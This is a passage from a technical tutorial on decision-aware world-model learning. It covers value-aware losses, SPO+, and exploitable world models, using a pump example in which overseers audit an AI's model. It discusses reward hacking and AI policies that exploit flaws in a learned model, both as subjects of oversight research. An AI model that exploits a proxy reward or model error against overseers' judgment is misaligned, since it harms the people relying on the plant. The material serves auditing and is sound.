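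The worst case is also hard to find when the value functions are neural networks. Farahmand's iterative version uses the planner's current value estimate instead. Many planners start with a rough estimate and improve it in rounds. In round k, the model only has to give the right expected value for the current estimate, V_k. The procedure fits a model to V_k, uses it to compute V_{k+1}, and then refits the model to V_{k+1}.

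For the pump, the first estimate is the best immediate reward, which is 1.0 when the pump is running. In the overseers' model, the estimate rises to about 1.9, then 2.6, and eventually 9.0. The score for the same four-point disagreement in Case 1 therefore rises from 0.04 in the first round to 0.36 at the end.

Farahmand proves that the regret of the final policy is at most a constant times the largest error in any round, plus a term that goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The constant depends on how much more often a state and action could occur under a policy than in the training data. If a policy could take actions that never appear in the data, the constant is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

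Farahmand notes that the value-weighted error can't exceed √(2·KL) times the largest value. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two predictions, and maximum likelihood reduces it. A close enough maximum-likelihood fit therefore guarantees accurate values. But for Case 1 this limit is about 2.6, about seven times the actual error of 0.36, and for the lamp it is infinite.

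### The link to Wasserstein distance

Value-aware learning turns out to be closely related to the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one prediction into the other. A function is *C-Lipschitz* if moving one unit between states changes its value by at most C. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if F contains all C-Lipschitz functions, then for each state and action

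worst-case loss = (C × W)²,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions. The proof relies on a classical result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which states that W equals the largest difference in expected value that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between the two predictions.

They also show how to find C. Let K_R be the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between states, and let K_P be the largest factor by which one step can move two states apart. If γK_P is below 1, the value function is C-Lipschitz with

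C = K_R / (1 − γK_P).

Suppose a working and a failed pump are one unit apart. The reward differs by at most 1.0, and the distance between the two does not change under "slow", so K_P is 1 and C is 10. The worst-case errors are then 0.4 and 1.5, slightly above the values of 0.36 and 1.35 found with V at 9. In a system where one step can double the distance between two states, γK_P would be 1.8 and the formula would give no limit.

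We haven't yet set the distance between a green lamp and a red one. If it is one unit, like the distance between working and failed, the lamp's error is 10 again. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the distance between states weights the errors by their effect on value. Bisimulation distance is a suitable choice, since it places the overseers' working and failed pumps 9.0 apart and the two lamp colours 0 apart. With that distance and C = 1, the errors are 0.36, 1.35 and 0. A Wasserstein distance built on differences between pixels has no particular connection to value, so an auditor shouldn't accept it as evidence that a model is value-aware.

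### When equal values hide wrong states

Farahmand didn't test the iterative version, and it often performed poorly when others did. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using a simulated pendulum. They trained a small neural network on the value-aware loss and updated the value estimate during training. The network fitted the first estimate well, then diverged rapidly once the estimate changed.

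The model had learned to predict states that the pendulum could never reach. The value estimate had no training data for those states, so its outputs there were meaningless, but some happened to match the value of the true next state, which made the loss low. When the value estimate changed, the values no longer matched, and the model was too far from any sensible prediction to recover. A linear model, which had less freedom to fit such coincidences, stayed stable.

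A correct value estimate would not remove the problem entirely, because the loss doesn't penalize predicting the wrong state if it has the same value as the true one. Suppose a pump's value falls by 2 for each unit of wear and rises by 1 for each unit of oil. A model that predicts one unit too much wear and two units too much oil has a value error of −2 + 2 = 0. Errors ten times as large would also cancel, so training on this loss would not correct them.

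Voelcker and colleagues' remedy, VaGraM, uses the slope of the value function at the next state that actually occurred. Their loss multiplies each feature's error by the slope for that feature before squaring:

loss = sum over features j of (∂V/∂s_j)² × (predicted s_j − actual s_j)².

The loss in the pump example is now 2² × 1² + 1² × 2² = 8, because errors in different features can no longer cancel. An error in the lamp's brightness adds nothing to the loss, since the slope for that feature is zero. The loss also never uses the value estimate at a state the model predicted.

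On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, VaGraM did no better than maximum likelihood when the network was large. When the network was reduced from four layers of 200 neurons to two layers of 64, the robot trained with maximum likelihood couldn't stay upright, while VaGraM kept almost all of its performance. Another test added irrelevant features that changed in complicated ways. Both methods still worked with 5 of these features. VaGraM did much better with 15, and neither method could keep the robot stable with 20.

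After correcting a bug in their code, Voelcker and colleagues found that VaGraM matched an established maximum-likelihood method on two other simulated robots but was unstable on a four-legged one called Ant, where the slopes of its value function varied sharply between data points. Normalising the value networks solved this for Ant but made performance worse on the other two robots. So weighting by value seems to help mainly when the model is too small for its task or the data contain many distractions.

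An auditor comparing two finished models doesn't have to worry about the value estimate changing during training, but she still has to choose V. Using the AI's own estimate is risky because if it wrongly gives a failed pump the same value as a running one, the value-weighted error in Case 1 is zero. She should also use values calculated from the overseers' model, and repeat the calculation with any costs that the AI's reward leaves out.

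She also can't assume that a model with a low value-aware loss describes the world correctly. Wei and colleagues warn that this makes such models hard to inspect, and that correcting one error may make the values worse. Suppose a pump on fast fails permanently 2% of the time. A model predicts that it fails 4% of the time, but also wrongly predicts that half of all failed pumps restart at once. The errors cancel, giving the right rate of permanent failure, so the model's value for "fast" is correct at 8.47 and leads to the choice of "slow". An engineer then corrects the 4% to 2%. The predicted rate of permanent failure falls to 1%, which raises the value of "fast" to 9.17 and leads to the wrong choice.

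### Four ways to connect a model to its decisions

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on decision-aware learning and sorted their methods into four groups. The value-aware losses belong to the *value-equivalence* group, which trains a model to give accurate values. *Distribution correction* adjusts for mismatches between the training data and the situations where the agent will use the model. *Control as inference* trains the model and the policy together, as one statistical problem. *Differentiable planning* treats the planner as part of the network, so training can account for how changes in the model alter the plan.

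Control as inference deserves particular attention from auditors, because it can make a model optimistic on purpose. In the version that Chow and colleagues published in 2020, the best model gives each next state a probability proportional to

P(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′)).

If a pump fails 5% of the time on the fast setting, and a running pump is valued at 9, this formula gives a failure rate of about one in 150,000. The exact number depends on the scale of the rewards, but good outcomes always look more likely than they are. The training compensates by penalising the policy where the model departs from reality. Eysenbach and colleagues developed a related method in 2022 and found that their model made goals appear closer than they were, which helped the agent learn when rewards were rare. An auditor who took the model's forecasts as the AI's actual estimate of the risk would be badly misled.

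Other methods are deliberately pessimistic. RAMBO (Rigter et al., 2022) learns from a fixed dataset and trains its model to predict low values where data are missing. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developers trained a model before treating a gap between the AI's forecasts and the overseers' as a disagreement about the world.

### Weighting by policy gradients

Some agents improve their policy directly instead of estimating the value of every action. They use the *policy gradient*, which measures how the policy's value would change if the policy became slightly more likely to take each action. Their model must be accurate enough to estimate this gradient correctly.

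In 2020, D'Oro and colleagues proposed a distribution-correction method called Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search. It keeps the maximum-likelihood loss but gives each recorded transition a weight:

loss = − sum over transitions of w × log P̂(s′ | s, a).

The weight w is larger for transitions that matter more to the policy gradient and for actions that the current policy takes more often than the policy that collected the data. Wei and colleagues describe a gridworld test in which the model was given the agent's actions but not its position, and still produced accurate policy gradients. The method also produced better policies than ordinary maximum likelihood on two simulated robots.

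But w applies to the whole transition. If a fast step gets a high weight, an error in the lamp's colour on that step gets the same high weight, so this method doesn't discard the lamp.

Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, compare the gradients themselves. Their loss is the size of the difference between the policy gradient in the real environment and in the model:

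loss = ‖∇V(π) − ∇V̂(π)‖.

In practice they take the values of actions from a separate estimate, so the model only determines which states the policy visits. According to Wei and colleagues, learning with this loss on a standard control problem was slower than with maximum likelihood and reached a worse result, but this loss did much better once irrelevant features were added. On simulated robots, the two performed about equally, with or without the irrelevant features.

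For the pump we can calculate the full gradient in each model. Suppose the policy runs slowly but might start running fast a small fraction of the time. Each unit of that fraction changes the pump's value at a rate of

1 − 81p.

In Case 1 this is +0.19 in the AI's model and −3.05 in the overseers', a gap of 3.24. In Case 2 it is −3.05 and −15.2, a gap of 12.15. Ranking the cases by the size of the gap again puts the harmless one, Case 2, first.

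In Case 1, the gradient points towards more fast running under the AI's model and less under the overseers' model, while in Case 2 it points towards less under both. The distance between the two gradients doesn't show this difference, so an auditor should compare their directions as well. For the pump, the sign of each gradient is the same however often the policy runs fast, but in larger problems the gradient describes only small changes to the current policy. Two models can predict the same effects for those changes and still predict different results for a very different policy.

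### Training through the planner

Differentiable planning tries to remove the gap between learning a model and using it. In Optimal Model Design, which Nikishin and colleagues published in 2022, a planner first works out the action values Q̂ that are optimal in the model. Training then checks those values against real transitions:

loss = average of ( r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a) )²,

where V̂ is the value of the next state according to Q̂. To reduce this loss, training needs to know how a small change in the model would alter Q̂. A theorem from calculus, the implicit function theorem, gives the answer from the planner's final solution, without retracing every step of the planning.

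Wei and colleagues report that the method beat maximum likelihood at balancing a pole and controlling one simulated robot when the network was too small or the observations included distractions. Nikishin and colleagues also showed that different models can lead to the same optimal policy, so a model that performs well isn't necessarily the true one.

Although the method plans, its loss doesn't compare the options. If the AI plans in its own model and we check the result against the overseers' model, the average error for "fast" is 0.33 in Case 1 and 1.22 in Case 2. Squaring those errors would widen the gap. The ranking of the two cases changes only if the loss is the reward that the resulting policy earns in the real environment. Amos and Yarats took that approach in 2020 with a planner that improves a whole sequence of actions at once. Their planner matched Dreamer, a leading model-based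 agent, on two simulated tasks with about a tenth of the data.

### Scoring the choice itself

The same problem arises in operations research. A delivery company may predict travel times and feed them to a program that picks the fastest route. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, calls this "predict-then-optimize" and points out that prediction error differs from decision error. Every predicted travel time can be wrong without affecting the decision, as long as the program still picks the fastest route.

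In their "Smart Predict, then Optimize" framework, Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed a loss that measures decision error directly, as the regret from choosing the option that is best according to the prediction. When the overseers are right, only Case 1 has any regret, so this is the first loss here to put the three disagreements in the right order.

Unfortunately, regret is very hard to train on. In Case 1, the regret is 2.10 for any predicted failure rate below the break-even point of 1.2% and zero for any rate above it. Small changes to a prediction of 1% make no difference, so training gets no indication of which way to move. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use an upper limit on the regret, called SPO+, which changes gradually. For a choice between two options it simplifies to

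SPO+ = max(0, m − 2m̂),

where m is the true lead of the better option and m̂ is the lead that the model predicts for it. In Case 1 "slow" really leads by 2.10, but the AI's model puts it behind by 0.17, which gives 2.45. In Case 2 the true lead is 5.43 and the predicted lead is 2.10, which gives 1.22. SPO+ is therefore above zero in the harmless case, but it still ranks Case 1 first.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 (lamp) |
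|---|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted error | 0.36 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Gap between policy gradients, starting from "always slow" | 3.24 | 12.15 | 0 |
| Error after planning in the AI's model | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0 |
| SPO+ | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Regret | 2.10 | 0 | 0 |

In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, SPO+ helped most when their simple prediction model couldn't capture how the costs behaved. Wei and colleagues leave this line of work out of their review because it mostly concerns single decisions, whereas reinforcement learning concerns sequences of decisions. We can apply it to the pump only by treating "always fast" and "always slow" as two options and predicting a value for each.

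An auditor doesn't need SPO+, because she isn't training anything and can use the regret directly. But she should know if the developers trained the model on such a loss. Starting from Case 1, training would raise the predicted failure rate from 1% to about 2.9% and then stop, because SPO+ would have reached zero. The model would then choose the right speed, but it would still predict that a pump on fast lasts 35 steps on average, compared with 20 in the overseers' model, so anyone who used its predictions to order spare parts would order too few.

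### Losses that favour too much certainty

The calculations so far used exact expected values. In a large problem, the usual shortcut is to draw one next state from the model and compare its value with that of the next state that occurred. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this shortcut can favour the wrong model.

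They treat the iterative value-aware loss and MuZero's loss as members of one family with two settings. The number m is how many steps the model predicts, and b is how many steps of real rewards go into the target before the value estimate takes over. The iterative loss has b = 0, while MuZero's has b of at least 1. When the model is stochastic, meaning that it draws its predictions at random, the one-sample version of the iterative loss has an expected value of

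(value-weighted error)² + variance of V under the model.

The problem is that the second term depends on how uncertain the model is, whether or not that uncertainty is correct. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and a running pump is valued at 9. Then three models score as follows.

| Failure rate in the model | Squared value-weighted error | Variance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 0 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
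| 1% | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The real pump's randomness adds the same amount to every row, so it doesn't affect the order. A model in which the pump never fails gets the best score, and the correct model comes last. The AI's estimate in Case 1 could have arisen this way, even with unlimited data.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two next states from the model, using them to estimate the extra variance, and subtracting it. This is possible because a model, unlike the real world, can produce any number of next states from the same starting point. They prove that the corrected loss no longer favours a wrong model over a correct one.

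MuZero's loss also trains the value estimate, which causes a further problem. The model draws one next state and the environment produces another, and training moves the value of the drawn state towards the outcome of the real one. Even with a perfect model of a pump that fails 5% of the time, the drawn state may be "failed" when the real pump is still working. If training used only fast steps like these, it would give working and failed pumps the same value, 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Subtracting the variance corrects the average but not the values of individual states. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the values separately, on states that really occurred.

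The original MuZero avoids both problems because its deterministic model always predicts the same next hidden state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead even in a random world. For the pump, it would predict a hidden state worth 8.55, between working and failed. That is enough to choose between the speeds, but an auditor could not recover a 5% chance of failure from it, because the same prediction would fit a pump that was certain to keep running and had become slightly less valuable.

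In tests on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, correcting the iterative loss brought no benefit when the problems were nearly deterministic. As the problems became more random, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values. MuZero's loss did badly even in the deterministic problems, because the models started out very uncertain.

They then trained agents on seven harder tasks with a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog. Correcting MuZero's loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid but had little effect on the dog. The iterative loss, which earlier researchers had found unstable, was stable with a modern network design and did at least as well as MuZero's loss. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog, although the simulator has no randomness. On the humanoid, a deterministic model with the iterative loss did best.

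An auditor can make the same mistake without training anything. If she runs each candidate model once from every logged situation and squares the difference in value between the simulated and real outcomes, she will rank a model in which the pump never fails above the correct one. Averaging several simulated outcomes before squaring helps only slowly. With ten per situation, a model with a 0% failure rate still gets the lowest score, and with a hundred, a model with a rate of about 4.5% does. She should subtract the variance that sampling adds to the score or, if the model can report its probabilities, calculate the expected value exactly. This is especially important when the world model is a language model, which normally samples its answers at random, as Voelcker and colleagues point out.

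## Testing whether two models reverse a choice

Regret put the three pump disagreements in the right order because regret is zero unless the two models rank some options differently. Looking for differences in ranking first, then measuring their size, is more direct.

A *reversal* is a pair of policies, π and π′, that two models rank in opposite order:

V₁(π) > V₁(π′) but V₂(π) < V₂(π′).

V₁ is the value in the AI's model and V₂ is the value in the overseers' model, both calculated with the pump working at the start. In Case 1, the two models reverse the choice between "always fast" and "always slow". They don't reverse it in Case 2, where "always slow" is better in both models, or in Case 3, where the lamp changes neither value.

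*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al.) calls two transition models *exploitable* if, with the same rewards in both, a given set of policies contains at least one reversal. The name refers to an AI that optimises in one model and ends up with a policy that is worse in the other.

### Why the ranking matters more than the values

They argue that a model is safe if it ranks policies in the right order. Designers use values to compare policies, so a model can get every value wrong and do no harm if the better policy still has the higher value. Suppose the AI's model leaves out a site fee of 0.3 per step, which the plant owes even after the pump has failed. Every policy's value is then 3.0 too high, but no choice between pump speeds changes. In Case 1 the largest error is only 2.28, but it affects "fast" and not "slow", so the choice changes.

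*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) shows that the error in a policy's value is exactly the sum, over all states and actions, of the one-step error times the discounted number of times the policy goes there. In Case 1, each fast step has an error of 0.33, and there are 6.90 discounted fast steps under the overseers' model, so the error for "fast" is 2.28. The error for "slow" is zero, so the difference between the two errors, which is what matters for the ranking, is also 2.28. "Fast" leads by 0.17 in the AI's model, so correcting the model puts "fast" behind by 2.10. In Case 2 the difference is larger, 3.33, but correcting it only increases a lead that "slow" already had.

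A model can also be accurate overall but rank options little better than chance. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested learned critics, which score how dangerous a robot's next move would be. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.78 and 0.86 at detecting danger across many situations. But a critic that was given only the situation, not the move, did as well as any of them. When the critics ranked 16 possible moves in the same situation, they scored about 0.55.

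Accurate values still matter when an option comes from outside the model. If a buyer offers 8.0 for the pump and the sale would end the site fee, the owner should accept, because running slowly is worth only 6.0. The AI's model leaves out the fee, so it gives a value of 9.0, which would lead him to refuse.

### Why nearly every difference reverses something

The main theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues is discouraging. It needs three definitions:

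- Two models are *equivalent* on a set of policies if they rank all of them in the same order.
- A model is *trivial* on the set if it gives every policy the same value.
- A set contains an *open* subset if it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different.

On any set that contains an open subset, two non-trivial models that aren't equivalent must have a reversal.

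We can picture each policy as a point on a map, and each model's value for that policy as the height of a landscape above it. The gradient is the uphill direction at a given point. If the two models' gradients point in different directions, even slightly, some step from that point goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other. If the step is short enough, the models rank the policies at its two ends in opposite orders, which is a reversal. There are no reversals only if both landscapes slope the same way everywhere. The landscapes then share the same contour lines, and climbing one means climbing the other, so the two models rank all policies alike.

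The proof extends this from a small region to the whole map, which works because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. For such functions, if the slopes line up throughout a small region, they line up everywhere.

For the pump, let q be the probability of running fast at each step. The value is

V(q) = (0.9 + 0.1q)/(0.1 + 0.9pq),

which rises with q if the failure rate p is below the break-even rate of 1.2% and falls if p is above it. In Case 1 it rises in the AI's model and falls in the overseers', so any two different values of q are a reversal. In Case 2 it falls in both, so the models are equivalent on these policies although their values are far apart.

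With a failure rate of 5%, the earlier rule "fast on green, slow on red" is worth 6.90 in the AI's model and 9.0 in the overseers'. The opposite rule, "slow on green, fast on red", is worth 9.0 in the AI's model and 6.90 in the overseers'. Case 3 therefore contains a reversal with a loss of 2.10 on each side, but only for operators who set the speed by the lamp, which is irrelevant.

Even Case 2 has reversals if the policy can change over time. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also prove their result for this wider class of policies. Running fast once and then slowly for ever scores 8.70 in the AI's model and 7.48 in the overseers'. Running slowly for 15 steps and then fast for ever scores 8.57 and 7.88, so the order of the two plans reverses. Nobody would choose either plan, since "always slow" beats both in both models.

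The theorem still applies if we ignore bad or erratic policies, because the set of policies within some small distance of the best value contains an open subset, and so does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. In Case 1, running fast at least 94% of the time is within 0.01 of the best value in the AI's model. Even within this range, going from 94% to 100% raises the value by 0.01 in the AI's model but lowers it by 0.09 in the overseers' model.

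A yes-or-no test over all policies is too strict to separate harmful differences from harmless ones. It becomes useful only with a shorter list of policies or a measure of how much each reversal matters.

### Finite lists, and the contrast with reward hacking

The definition of exploitability is modelled on one for *reward hacking*, where an AI optimises a stand-in for the true reward and does worse by the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, with the same transitions in both. They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A stand-in reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it may score a better plan the same as a worse one but never scores the worse one higher.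 A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

They prove that hacking is unavoidable, in the same way as exploitation, for sets of policies that contain an open subset. For a finite set, any reward function has another, neither trivial nor equivalent to it, that never reverses the order of two policies in the set. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' discounted visit counts must not all lie on one line.

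For transition models, even the corrected conditions don't guarantee that an interesting pair exists. One counterexample has two states and three policies. The first policy earns 1 in both states, the second earns nothing in either, and the third earns 1 in only one of them. The policies rank in the same order whatever the transitions, so every pair of models is equivalent and none is interesting.

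This counterexample is harmless because all the models agree. It shows only that no general recipe exists for making a simplified transition model that is safe on a given list. The recipe for rewards works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, and changing the rewards leaves the weights fixed, while changing the transitions changes the weights. Rewards can also take any value, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Whether other conditions would give a guarantee for finite lists is an open question. Overseers who already have two models and a list of plans can check the list directly.

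### The size of a reversal and the safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are everywhere, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a graded version. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if each prefers a different policy in some pair by more than ε:

V₁(π) − V₁(π′) > ε and V₂(π′) − V₂(π) > ε.

They then work out how far ahead an AI can plan before this becomes possible. If both preferences exceed ε, the errors in the two policies' values must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. The tight simulation lemma limits how large any such error can be. Setting that limit equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*,

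H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

where δ is the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At any effective horizon up to H, the models cannot be ε-exploitable, whichever policies are allowed. A simpler and more cautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

In Case 1, δ is 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.17, the safe horizon is about 2.7 steps, while the pump's effective horizon is 10. At 10 steps, the formula rules out only reversals in which both preferences exceed 2.65.

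No better formula is possible from δ alone. Suppose two buttons earn the same, but one breaks the machine 4% of the time, and the two models differ on which one. Under each model, the other model's choice then has an expected loss of exactly 2.65. Most disagreements are milder than this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the formula with the actual reversals in four pairs of three-state models, also with a horizon of 10. Two pairs had no reversal, but the formula allowed reversals of up to 7.83 and 5.58. In the other two pairs, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

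At the same tolerance, the safe horizon is 1.7 steps in Case 2 and 1.2 steps for the lamp. The formula makes Case 1 look the safest of the three because it depends on total variation distance, which was also misleading for these cases earlier.

Shortening the AI's horizon until the models agree isn't necessarily an improvement either. With an effective horizon below 3.2 steps, both pump models favour "fast", because a possible breakdown has little effect on the plan's value over so short a horizon. Above 12.1 steps, both favour "slow", so the reversal occurs only between these two horizons. An AI restricted to 2.7 steps would agree with overseers who use the same horizon and run the pump fast, which still loses 2.10 over the horizon that matters for the plant.

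### Reading the two regrets separately

A reversal counts as larger than ε only if both preferences exceed ε, so its score is the smaller of the two. In Case 1, "fast" is better by 0.17 under the AI's model, and "slow" is better by 2.10 under the overseers' model. The score is 0.17, which doesn't reflect the larger harm of choosing "fast" under the overseers' model. Swapping the two models, so that the AI favors "slow" and the overseers favor "fast", would give the same score, although the danger would be different.

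Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their definition of hacking. An optimiser is unlikely to find complex behaviour that scores low on its own reward, so they worry much less about the optimiser missing good behaviour than about it finding bad behaviour. They suggest counting a reversal only if the loss in *true* reward exceeds a threshold.

Neither side's model at the pump is known to be true, so it is better to report both regrets, 2.10 for wrongly trusting the AI and 0.17 for wrongly overruling it. Both are needed to calculate how sure anyone would have to be before letting the AI go ahead. If one of the two models is right, and the choice is between "always fast" and "always slow", running fast is worthwhile only if the probability that the AI's model is right exceeds 2.10/(2.10 + 0.17), or about 92%.

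The sizes of the two regrets also help in deciding what to do next. When the AI's regret is small and the overseers' is large, as here, choosing the cautious option sacrifices little. When both are large, a mistake in either direction would do a lot of damage, so it is worth gathering evidence before acting. When both are small, the choice hardly matters.

### Checking a short list of plans

For a finite list of plans, the check takes four steps.

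1. List the plans, including the AI's first choice, the overseers' first choice and any fallback, such as shutting down.
2. Calculate the value of each plan in both models. If the overseers care about costs that the AI's reward leaves out, such as oil in a river, repeat this with those costs included.
3. Mark every pair that the models rank in opposite order.
4. Record both regrets for each marked pair, and sort the pairs by the overseers' regret and then by the AI's.

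Suppose the plant in Case 1 could also run fast for ten steps and then slowly, or sell the pump for 8.0. The mixed plan is worth 9.12 under the AI's model and 7.34 under the overseers' model. Five of the six pairs of options are then reversals.

| AI's model prefers | Overseers' model prefers | Overseers' regret if the AI decides | AI's regret if the overseers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | slow | 2.10 | 0.17 |
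| fast for ten steps, then slow | slow | 1.66 | 0.12 |
| fast | sell | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| fast for ten steps, then slow | sell | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| fast | fast for ten steps, then slow | 0.44 | 0.05 |

The overseers should look first at the pair that sets one model's best option against the other's, which is the top row here. Scoring each pair by its smaller regret would instead rank "fast" against "sell" first, with 1.10. But both models assign a higher value to "slow" than to selling, so nobody would sell while "slow" was available. The other rows become relevant if an option is removed, for example if the owner forbids slow running.

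The list should also include plans that respond to what happens. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two actions and two models. In the first model, the first action earns 1 and the second does nothing, while in the second model, the first action does nothing and the second earns 4. Repeating the first action forever is worth 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. Trying it once, then switching to the second action if nothing happens, is worth 1 and 2, because the one-step delay halves the reward of 4. Neither side would propose this plan if it considered only its own model, but the plan is never worse than repeating the first action, and the first try shows which model is right.

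Estimating values by simulation also requires enough runs to be confident of the order. In the AI's model, the return from "always fast" varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so reducing the standard error to half of the 0.17 lead takes about 450 runs. Simulating those runs takes little compute, but finding out which ranking is right requires real-world trials.

Ariq and Ahmad tested how much a learned model can reduce the need for such trials. They trained 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking robot, and ranked them with a learned model. Their rank correlations imply that the model reversed roughly 2% of the 990 pairs on the cheetah and 10% on the walker. They then used trials in the original simulator, which stood in for reality, to eliminate policies. They hoped that starting two policies from the same conditions would make the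 model's errors on them similar, so that comparing them would take fewer trials. But the policies soon moved into different situations, and the errors were almost uncorrelated. With eight trials per policy, the method certified a winner in 13% of decisions on the cheetah and none on the walker.

A longer list of plans also makes it more likely that the top one ranks first because the model overestimates it. When Ariq and Ahmad enlarged the pool from 8 policies to 32, the regret from choosing the model's top-ranked policy nearly doubled on the walker but fell on the cheetah, where the ranking was almost perfect.

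### Searching a large policy space

An AI that controls a robot has too many possible policies to list, and optimising a policy inside a model often exposes the model's mistakes by accident. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a policy that usually achieved the perfect score of 2,100 in a learned model of a video game. In the real game it did worse than a random policy, so the model had reversed the order of the two policies.

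Ariq and Ahmad gave ten of their policies on each task 500 further training steps inside the learned model. This produced reversals in 30% of cases on the cheetah and 20% on the walker. On average the model's predicted returns fell too, so most of the damage wasn't the familiar kind in which predicted reward rises while real reward falls. In one case, however, the real return dropped from 329 to 150 while the predicted return barely changed, from 372 to 373.

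Overseers can search for such policies on purpose. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, look for the policy with the largest gap in value between a model and the real world:

largest |V₁(π) − V₂(π)| over all policies π.

This search can provably be turned into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The searching agent's reward is the one-step error between the two models, so the agent learns to go wherever the errors add up. The one-step error depends on the values of later states, which change with the policy, so a separate function, called a critic, is used to measure it. The critic's error provably limits the gap in value. In a small two-dimensional test, training a model against such an agent reduced the model's errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

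The same search works with the overseers' model in place of the real world, but it finds gaps in value rather than reversals. At the pump it would return "always fast" in both Case 1 and Case 2, with the larger gap in Case 2. The overseers should therefore compare the result with a baseline, such as their own preferred policy. A better search would consider only the policies that the AI's model ranks above the baseline, and look for the one with the largest loss in the overseers' model. In Case 1, with "slow" as the baseline, this search finds "always fast", with a loss of 2.10. In Case 2 it finds nothing among policies that choose a speed based on the pump's current state.

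Engineers already use a similar method to compare two versions of a control system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes running two simulators in parallel as one larger simulator. A reinforcement learning agent then searches for conditions in which the system under test fails and the baseline doesn't. To compare world models, the overseers could run each plan in both models and reward the search for finding plans that would be chosen only under the AI's model.

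A second model is valuable here because the AI's own model may give no sign that a plan will fail. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studied planners that repeatedly sample hundreds of action sequences and concentrate on the ones their model rates highest. Longer searches sometimes replaced a plan that worked with one that failed despite the model's high rating, and no score the study tried reliably distinguished the two.

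### What distances between reward functions can do

Researchers can compare reward functions using a distance tied directly to regret, but they still have no such distance for transition models. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first one, called EPIC. It begins by removing differences that can't affect a choice. One such difference is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 1 for a working pump and 0 for a failed one, shaping charges 0.1 for each step that the pump survives and 1.0 when it breaks. The discounted sum of these charges is 1.0 under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

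EPIC cancels the shaping by subtracting average rewards, then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under reward A of following the best policy for reward B is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D/(1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of reward A, and K allows for transitions that the optimal policies make more often than the chosen set does. Swapping A and B gives a separate limit for the other side's regret. The result holds for any transitions that the two sides share, even ones nobody has seen yet. However, the limit is loose. For the pump, with all transitions weighted equally, it can be about 860 times the distance, so it is uninformative unless the distance is below roughly 0.01.

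A small EPIC distance guarantees low regret, but regret can be low even when the distance is large. For example, if actions affected neither the next state nor the reward, every policy would do equally well whatever the distance. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by taking the transitions into account. Its distances also ignore differences in reward that average out over the next state, and they are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Multiplied by suitable constants, a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst regret under one reward function, across all pairs of policies that the other ranks in the opposite order or as tied. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

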